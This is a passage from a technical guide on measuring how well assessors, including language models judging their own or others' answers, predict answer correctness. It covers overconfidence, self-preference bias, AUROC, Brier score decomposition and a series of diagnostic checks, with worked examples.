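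Other measures from the same models could predict correctness better. When Gemini stated its confidence along with its answer, the AUROC was 0.812, compared with 0.507 for its P(True) score. This result was unusual. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5%, with an AUROC of only 0.522. For Llama, how often five sampled answers agreed gave an AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.568 from asking it whether it was right. An outsider can measure agreement just as well if it can query the answering model repeatedly.

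How weak self-assessment is also varies by task. On TableBench, a harder set of questions about tables, stated confidence and P(True) had AUROCs from 0.423 to 0.768, compared with 0.776 to 0.858 for methods based on agreement between answers. Stated confidence was also much less informative than an outside assessor in Hayes and colleagues' comparison with Pinocchio.

Coding gives similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, except in the Claude family.

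In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine paid coding tasks, chosen so that each model could solve half of them. Without other information about a task, a model's best estimate of its chance of success was therefore 0.5. The models' average estimates stayed above 0.5 even after the models had seen the results of their earlier attempts.

Working on a task didn't reliably improve the models' estimates of whether they would succeed. Ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of repairing real software, and again after submitting their work. Only four had a final AUROC significantly higher than their AUROC after the first step. Several Claude Sonnet models' estimates improved at first, then got worse as the models slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail.

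### Leniency toward one's own mistakes

Access to the answering model's internal state can also be a disadvantage. A model that made a mistake because it learned something false may rely on the same false information to check its answer.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote each one. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others', even after adjustments for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each answering model's mistakes were. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' mistakes would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

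The problem extends to related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that verifiers were biased toward accepting wrong solutions from their own model family. The more closely a verifier's output distribution resembled the subject's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from checks by a model from another family. This matches the earlier formula for a judge that compares answers, in which the AUROC falls as the judge becomes more likely to make the same mistake as the subject.

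The same bias can affect classifiers trained on activations. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, selected answers whose correctness conflicted with the model's confident judgement. Classifiers trained on correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Some apparent private evidence of correctness may therefore be the model's judgement of its answer. An ordinary test can't distinguish them because that judgement usually agrees with the answer's actual correctness.

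### How much being external can explain

Outside assessors seem to be most limited on questions that test memory, because different models remember different facts. Even on these questions, in Ashuach and colleagues' run with Qwen-3-32B, using the best other model's activations instead of the answering model's own lowered AUROC by at most about 0.03 on the full test sets. The drop could be larger for other models or methods, because the models tested had at most 32 billion parameters and simple classifiers may miss some of the evidence available only inside the answering model.

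Using an outside model also lowers performance only slightly when the assessor can read a long answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), classifiers used a model's activations to find invented names and other false details. Running them on text from a different model usually changed the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token at which a false passage begins. An outside model could match or beat the answering model on this task, even when the outside model was smaller.

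For maths, the evidence suggests that an outside model is no worse than the answering model at judging whether an answer is correct. For questions about medical images, an outside model has an advantage because it is less likely to mark the answering model's mistakes as correct.

The answer is less certain for coding, since Barkan and colleagues tested only self-assessment. On Spider, where models turn questions into database queries, Xiao and colleagues' assessor had an AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B's answers, compared with 0.810 for Qwen's own P(True) score. This shows that an external assessor can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones well on such tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being external, because the assessor was trained on correctness labels and Qwen's score wasn't.

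None of these differences is large enough to explain an AUROC near 0.5 on a task where other assessors reach 0.8. Hayes and colleagues' prompted judge scored 0.33 lower than Pinocchio, even though both were external.

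## How to tell an uninformative assessor from an informative one

An assessor's scores can cluster near one half in much the same way whether they contain no information about correctness or good information compressed into a narrow range. Telling these cases apart takes labelled answers and a series of checks, best run starting with those that take the least work. The early checks establish whether the scores contain information, and the later ones show where it comes from and whether the labels are reliable.

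One invented example illustrates most of them. A subject gives 100 answers, and 60 are right. An assessor scores 50 of them at 0.45, and 15 of those (30%) are right. It scores the other 50 at 0.55, and 45 of those (90%) are right.

### Plot right and wrong answers separately

A good first step is to plot separate histograms of the scores for right and wrong answers on the same axis. In the example, right answers have a mean score of 0.525 and wrong ones 0.463, a gap that is easy to miss on an axis from 0 to 1. Zooming in shows that three quarters of the right answers have the higher of the assessor's two scores, compared with one eighth of the wrong ones.

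The plot should use the raw scores. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) rescales each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 before computing calibration error. This leaves AUROC unchanged but would hide a cluster near one half.

A spike at exactly 0.5 often comes from the software, because some programs record 0.5 when they can't find a number in the assessor's reply. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which compares language models' forecasts, leaves failed replies out because they don't occur at random and filling in 0.5 would bias the comparison. Counting the failures and reading a few raw replies takes minutes and can make further investigation unnecessary.

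*UniScale* shows why one histogram isn't enough. Its verifier, described earlier, gave wrong answers an average score of 0.60 and right answers 0.88. The average for wrong answers alone might suggest an uninformative assessor. The scores of right answers also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.29. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.506. Its square is 0.256, so even a straight-line rule fitted to these scores would have a Brier score about 26% lower than always predicting the base rate.

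Two features of the data make the verifier harder to assess. The 105,840 answers came from only 210 questions, so part of the verifier's AUROC may reflect which questions were hard. The system also returns the candidate its verifier scores highest, so the wrong answers were probably selected for high scores, which raised their average.

### Compare with a constant and compute AUROC

The natural baseline for an assessor is a constant score equal to the base rate. In the example, always answering 0.6, the base rate, gives a Brier score of 0.24, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The assessor's Brier score is 0.2225, which looks like a very small improvement.

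*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tests whether a difference like this is real by subtracting one forecaster's squared error from the other's on each question and averaging the differences. Pairing the errors removes variation caused by some questions being harder than others. The same method can compare an assessor with a constant. In the example, the average difference is −0.0175, with a 95% interval from about −0.039 to 0.004, so 100 answers aren't enough to show that the assessor beats the constant. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the interval would run from about −0.024 to −0.011.

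AUROC gives a much clearer result on the same 100 answers. It is 0.81, with a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 0.89. The Brier comparison is weak here because the Brier score also penalises the assessor for squeezing its scores into a narrow range.

An interval matters most when the AUROC is close to 0.5. If an uninformative assessor gives every answer a different score, its AUROC has a standard error of

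√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

where m is the number of right answers and n the number of wrong ones. With 60 and 40, this is 0.059, so values from 0.38 to 0.62 are unremarkable. With 600 and 400, the range shrinks to 0.46 to 0.54. An AUROC of 0.58 on 100 answers is therefore hardly evidence of anything.

Bootstrapping gives a confidence interval for the AUROC without a formula. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, recomputes the AUROC, and repeats. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses 1,000 such samples and takes the middle 95% of the results. When the subject has answered each question several times, the researcher should draw whole questions rather than single answers, as Bulut (2026) does in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so drawing them singly would make the interval too narrow.

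### Split the Brier score

The Brier score mixes two faults that need different remedies, and a formula usually called Murphy's decomposition, after a 1973 paper, separates them. Group the answers by score. Let group k contain a share w of the answers, all with score s, and let a be the fraction of them that are right. By the identity from the earlier section on missing information, the group's mean squared error is

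(s − a)² + a(1 − a).

Averaging over the groups gives the whole Brier score. The average of a(1 − a) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (a − b)², where b is the base rate. Therefore

Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ w(a − b)² + Σ w(s − a)².

The first term is the uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the base rate. The third is the calibration error. Many papers call it "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.

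In the example, the uncertainty is 0.24. The groups' accuracies are 0.3 and 0.9, each 0.3 from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.09. The scores differ from these accuracies by 0.15 and 0.35, so the calibration error is (0.0225 + 0.1225) / 2 = 0.0725. The total is 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.0725 = 0.2225.

| Scores | AUROC | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
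| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Always 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.0725 | 0.2225 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 and 0.9 (recalibrated) | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Both constants have zero resolution, and rescaling cannot raise it. The assessor's resolution is more than a third of the uncertainty, but its calibration error cancels most of the benefit.

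*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this formula and proves that resolution equals the variance of the recalibrated scores. The spread of the recalibrated scores therefore shows how informative an assessor is. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.05 for the raw scores and 0.3 for the recalibrated ones.

One weakness of resolution is that it ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. An assessor that gives 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one has the highest possible resolution, because its scores perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC of 0 shows that the scores are reversed, so it helps to report both measures.

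Small samples also inflate resolution, because the groups' accuracies differ by chance. For an uninformative assessor with K groups, N answers and a base rate of b, the expected resolution is about (K − 1)b(1 − b)/N. With ten groups, 200 answers and a base rate of 0.6, that is 0.011. A calibrated assessor with two equally common scores and an AUROC of 0.60 has a true resolution of about 0.01, so a measured resolution of that size could easily be noise.

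### Recalibrate on held-out labels

Recalibration tests whether a better scale would make the scores useful. An evaluator fits a recalibration rule on half of the labelled answers, applies it to the other half, and compares the Brier scores before and after with that of a constant prediction. The constant should also come from the first half, so that neither it nor the rule is fitted to the test labels.

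In the example, recalibration would lower the Brier score from 0.2225 to about 0.15 in a large enough sample, compared with 0.24 for always predicting the base rate. Assessors that always output 0.5, or always output 0.6, would score 0.24 after recalibration. *Calibration in Context* (2026) uses this comparison to define the parts of the Brier score. Calibration error is the loss that perfect recalibration removes, and discrimination is the remaining advantage over the base rate. The same definitions work for log loss.

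Fitting the two-parameter rule described earlier helps with the diagnosis. For example, turning 0.45 into 0.3 and 0.55 into 0.9 takes a log-odds multiplier of about 7.6 and a shift of about 0.67. A multiplier far above 1 means the scores were too close together. If the multiplier is near 1 but the shift is large, the assessor probably learned on data with a different base rate. If the scores vary but are uninformative, the multiplier will be near zero. A negative multiplier means correct answers tend to get lower scores than incorrect ones.

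You can't tell from a large multiplier why the scores are close to one half. The training labels may have been noisy, or the judge may avoid the ends of its rating scale. Recalibration can also fail when higher-scored answers aren't consistently more likely to be correct. If answers scored 0.2 and 0.8 are usually wrong and those scored 0.5 are usually right, a rule that preserves the order of the scores will recover little of the information in them, even though their resolution is high.

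### Why a low calibration error proves little

Many papers report only ECE, which can't distinguish an uninformative assessor from an informative one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes an assessor that always gives the overall accuracy as its score and so has no calibration error, like assessor D in the first section. In the example above, ECE ranks the constant 0.6 first, the constant 0.5 second and the only informative assessor last.

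In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on factual and maths questions and compared the confidence the models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Over all the test questions, the two signals had similar ECEs, 0.036 and 0.043, but agreement had more than twice the resolution.

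That comparison used partly different questions for each signal. On the 842 questions that had both, resolution was still twice as high for agreement as for stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032). The ECEs were no longer similar. Agreement had a worse ECE (0.070 against 0.037) but a clearly better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because its values were near the base rate, which was 0.28 on these questions.

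*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) contains an extreme example. A trained output layer had a resolution of 0.064, compared with about 0.029 for a prompted judge. But the output layer's calibration error was about 0.07, which would make its raw Brier score no better than that of a constant prediction. Anyone who looked only at calibration or only at the raw Brier score could easily discard the most informative method in the comparison.

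Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, agree that ECE rewards constant predictions, but they consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities match how often answers are correct. That is a fair point about a system that acts on the probability itself. For diagnosis, discrimination matters more than calibration, because a hundred or so labels can often repair calibration, while a lack of discrimination requires a different readout, input or model.

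### Skill scores and yes-or-no judges

Brier scores from subjects with different accuracies aren't comparable, because the constant prediction's score changes with the base rate. The simplest correction is a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the assessor's Brier score to the constant prediction's. In the example, the skill score is 0.07 before recalibration and 0.375 afterwards.

Winkler's score, which Pacchiardi and colleagues use in PredictaBoard, makes the correction separately for each answer. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) traces the idea to papers by Murphy in 1988 and Winkler in 1994. For each answer, the calculation subtracts the assessor's squared error from that of a constant prediction at the base rate b. It divides the difference by the largest improvement possible for a prediction on the same side of b as the assessor's, which is (1 − b)² above b and b² below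 it. Winkler's score is the average of these results over all the answers.

On Winkler's score, the constant gets 0 and a worse assessor can get less. With a base rate of 0.6, an assessor score of 0.9 gives (0.16 − 0.01) / 0.16 = 0.94 if the answer is right and (0.36 − 0.81) / 0.16 = −2.8 if it is wrong. The example's assessor gets 0.05 from its raw scores and 0.41 after recalibration. A Winkler's score near zero therefore proves that an assessor is uninformative only if its scores are well calibrated.

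Judges that answer only "yes" or "no" need a different measure. Sensitivity is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's J, defined as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 for a judge that always outputs "yes", always outputs "no", or picks between them at random with any fixed probability. In terms of J, the earlier formula for the AUROC of yes-or-no verdicts is (1 + J)/2.

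The judge with the higher accuracy can be the worse one. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contained one. Judge A found 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, for a J of 0.61. Judge B found 57% and cleared 92%, for a J of 0.49, but its accuracy was 90%, compared with 85% for A. A judge that cleared every response would have had a higher accuracy than either, at 91.7%, but a J of 0.

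If one subject is right ten percentage points more often than another, a judge with the same error rates for both will measure a difference of 10 × J points, or two points when J = 0.2.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction that reverses this shrinkage. If a judge accepts a share r of all answers, the estimated true accuracy is (r + specificity − 1) / J. With sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 and r = 0.72, the estimate is 0.42 / 0.6 = 0.70. The correction becomes unreliable as J approaches zero. At J = 0.05, an error of one percentage point in r changes the estimate by 20 points.

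Error rates from one task may not apply to another. When Iyengar used judges' pooled error rates to predict the benefit of majority voting, the prediction for GPQA was about twice the real gain. For a language model that checks software patches, estimating the error rates separately for each issue cut the prediction error from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

### Test within benchmarks and within questions

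An assessor can reach an AUROC of 0.81 just by recognising which benchmark a question came from. Suppose the 50 answers scored 0.55 in the example all belong to one benchmark, on which the subject is right 90% of the time, and the 50 scored 0.45 belong to another, on which it is right 30% of the time. Every number in the table above stays the same. But within each benchmark all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the assessor can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

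Bulut gives the general formula. If a share λ of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer come from the same group, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC.

In the two-benchmark example, 750 of the 2,400 pairs come from the same benchmark, so λ is 0.31. The between-benchmark AUROC is 0.95, so the pooled AUROC is 0.31 × 0.5 + 0.69 × 0.95 = 0.81.

A group can also be the answers to a single question. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, imagine two questions with ten answers each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. They found a milder form of this in five models. The models' certainty about each word they wrote was better at identifying easy questions than at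 identifying right answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was close to chance at identifying right answers to the same question.

Bulut shows that a pooled AUROC can be high without any information about the particular answer. For 192,315 solutions to maths problems by the language model DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on whether the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded reached an AUROC of 0.873.

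Bulut also rebuilt a published kind of classifier that predicts success from a model's activations after four tokens of its solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 on a mixed set of problems, but its average within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare. Although the two figures come from different samples of attempts, the 22 problems contained 94% of the failures, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the drop.

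This test needs several answers to the same question, some right and some wrong. With one answer per question, λ is zero for questions, and the pooled AUROC compares no answers to the same question. One can instead train a question-only assessor on the same data and compare it with the one that reads the answer. Bulut's baseline used the problem's difficulty level, its topic and simple counts of its text. Adding measurements from the start of the solution raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17.

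An assessor that fails the within-question test can still be useful. Zhou, Zhu and their colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many answers to sample for each question, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. This was slightly more accurate than sampling 256 answers to every question and used 17.6% as many tokens.

### Shuffle the labels

A permutation test measures how often shuffled labels give an AUROC at least as high as the real one. If k of n shuffles do, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). Twenty shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048, so a thousand or so is a better choice.

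The meaning of a shuffle test depends on which labels are shuffled together. In the two-benchmark example, shuffling labels across all 100 answers gives AUROCs around 0.5, so the real 0.81 looks highly significant. This shows that the scores are related to correctness in some way. Shuffling only within each benchmark preserves both success rates and gives an AUROC of 0.81 every time, which shows that the scores contain no information beyond which benchmark an answer came from. Hayes and colleagues shuffled within questions for the same reason when they tested Pinocchio.

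Another useful check for a trained assessor is to shuffle the training labels and train it again. If its AUROC on the real test labels is then reliably above 0.5, something is wrong with the experiment, such as a feature that contains the answer key. As a related control, Ghosh and colleagues applied their classifiers to the last token of the prompt before the model had processed it, where there should be no signal, and required an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6. They dropped one of their 30 combinations of model and task because it scored 0.634.

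### Plant answers whose correctness is certain

Planted answers test the assessor without relying on the subject or the grader. For a question about the capital of Australia, the planted answers might be "Canberra" (right), "Sydney" (wrong but plausible) and "Yes" (irrelevant). Because the question stays the same, any difference between the scores must come from the answer. An assessor that gives all three the same score is ignoring the answer or never receives it.

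A few questions are enough to detect a complete failure. An assessor that ranks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of putting the right answer first in all of ten pairs.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran such tests on judges that had the reference answers to trivia questions. The test answers were an exact copy of the reference answer, the words "Yes" and "Sure", and a repetition of the question. Most judges were good at rejecting the repeated question, but some accepted many of the "Yes" and "Sure" answers. Llama-2 70B was one of the worst, although its agreement with people on real answers was fairly high. Several judges rejected some of the copied reference answers, which suggests a problem with the prompt or with following instructions, since comparing two identical strings takes no knowledge of the subject.

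Leniency and lack of information are separate problems. Thakur and colleagues modelled each judge as giving the right verdict with probability P and otherwise saying "correct" with probability L. Sensitivity is then P + (1 − P)L and specificity is P + (1 − P)(1 − L), so J, their sum minus one, equals P regardless of L. For Llama-2 70B, they estimated P = 0.66 and L = 0.99. By this model, the judge accepted nearly all right answers and about a third of wrong ones, so it was very lenient but far from uninformative.

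Some planted mistakes should be subtle. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of incomplete answers, such as "Edward" for "Edward VI". An assessor that catches "Yes" but misses "Sydney" probably lacks knowledge. Good results on planted mistakes may not carry over to natural ones, as *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* found with a verifier for program repairs.

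### Audit the labels

All the checks except planted answers depend on the labels. Random labelling mistakes only pull the AUROC toward 0.5, but mistakes related to the scores can push it in either direction.

Suppose an assessor gives every short answer the same high score and every long answer the same low score. There are 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each are right, so length doesn't predict correctness. The grader labels all the short answers correctly but rejects 40% of the right long answers because they contain extra words. The labels then show 50% accuracy for short answers and 30% for long ones, which gives the assessor an apparent AUROC of 0.60 when its true AUROC is 0.50. More data graded the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 0.60 without correcting the error.

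Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that such shared biases distort AUROC, and show that this happens in practice. They compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty, using seven kinds of grader on four datasets and four models. Graders that measure word overlap with a reference tended to favour short answers. Under those graders, answer length alone was competitive with more sophisticated methods, but it ranked last when language models did the grading.

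People labelled 450 of the answers, and the language-model graders agreed best with those labels. But a language-model grader can share other biases with an assessor, especially if both come from the same model family and mark the same convincing mistakes as correct. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking such graders against human labels before each new use.

An audit should sample separately from each kind of grader, because a high overall accuracy can hide one grader's errors. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 labels, about 50 from each of four automatic graders, and 195 (97.5%) were correct. All five mistakes came from the symbolic maths grader, which had rejected right answers because of their formatting, so that grader was only about 90% accurate.

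The answers on which the score and the label disagree most are the best place to find grading mistakes. But correcting only those mistakes makes the assessor look better than it is, because wrong labels that happen to match its scores stay in the data. Checking a random sample avoids this, as does checking a properly weighted sample that also includes answers on which the score and the label agree.

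### What the scores reveal without labels

When there are no labels yet, a model's scores may still help predict how well it will do. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that predicted outcomes from rows of tables, such as whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. Across 31 datasets, the standard deviation of the scores was the best single predictor of AUROC, explaining about 60% of the variation between datasets for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B.

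The extended test covered 316 tasks. For GPT-4o-mini, the average AUROC was 0.84 on tasks where the scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 across all tasks. Asking the models to rate their own skill at a task was much less useful, particularly for the weaker models.

There were large exceptions, and the researchers recommend using the method to screen tasks, not to replace labels. Grading answers may also differ from predicting outcomes in tables, because a judge can be confidently wrong about a whole class of convincing mistakes. Near-identical scores are a good reason to collect labels before using an assessor, but labels are still worth collecting when the scores are widely spread.

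### Find the cause of weak discrimination

If the labels are sound and the AUROC is still near 0.5, the most reliable way to find out why is to change one thing at a time and score the same answers again.

The way a score is read from a judge's output is the easiest thing to change. *Auditing the Judge* compares yes-or-no verdicts with the probability of "yes" from the same judges. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the verdicts had an AUROC of 0.582 and the probabilities 0.873. The gap was at least 0.14 in all six combinations of model and dataset. A judge whose verdicts look nearly useless may therefore only need its output read differently.

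If a finer readout doesn't help, the next test is to give the assessor a reference answer or the source document. An improvement shows that it can use the evidence, but not whether it previously lacked a fact or the skill to work out the answer. If a more capable assessor does well on the original input, that input contained enough evidence. Training the weaker assessor on a few thousand labelled answers then shows whether it can learn to use that evidence. If all of these fail, missing information becomes the most likely explanation, though a better assessor's success could still disprove it.

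| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Many scores are exactly 0.5 | Failed parsing or a mistake in reading tokens | Read the raw outputs and score a few planted answers |
| Scores lie near one half, but AUROC is well above 0.5 | Squeezed scale | Recalibrate on held-out labels |
| AUROC is near 0.5 and ECE is near zero | Missing information or ability, with scores at the base rate | Add a reference answer, then try a stronger assessor |
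| AUROC is near 0.5 and the Brier score is worse than a constant's | Confident scores unrelated to correctness | Try another readout, then train on labelled answers |
| Verdicts are near chance, but token probabilities rank well | Detail lost in the verdict | Use the probabilities and recalibrate them |
| AUROC is clearly below 0.5 | Reversed labels or tokens, or an effect of pooling benchmarks | Check the coding, then compute AUROC within benchmarks |
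| AUROC is high overall but near 0.5 within benchmarks | The assessor recognises the benchmark | Shuffle labels within benchmarks |
| AUROC is good within benchmarks but near 0.5 within questions | The assessor judges the question, not the answer | Plant right and wrong answers to the same question |
| The assessor rejects irrelevant answers but accepts plausible mistakes | Missing knowledge or skill | Have the assessor answer the questions itself |
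| Ranking is good, but the mean score is far from the base rate | Different base rate in training | Recalibrate with labels from the new subject |
| AUROC changes a lot with the choice of grader | Grading mistakes related to the scores | Have people label a random sample from each grader |
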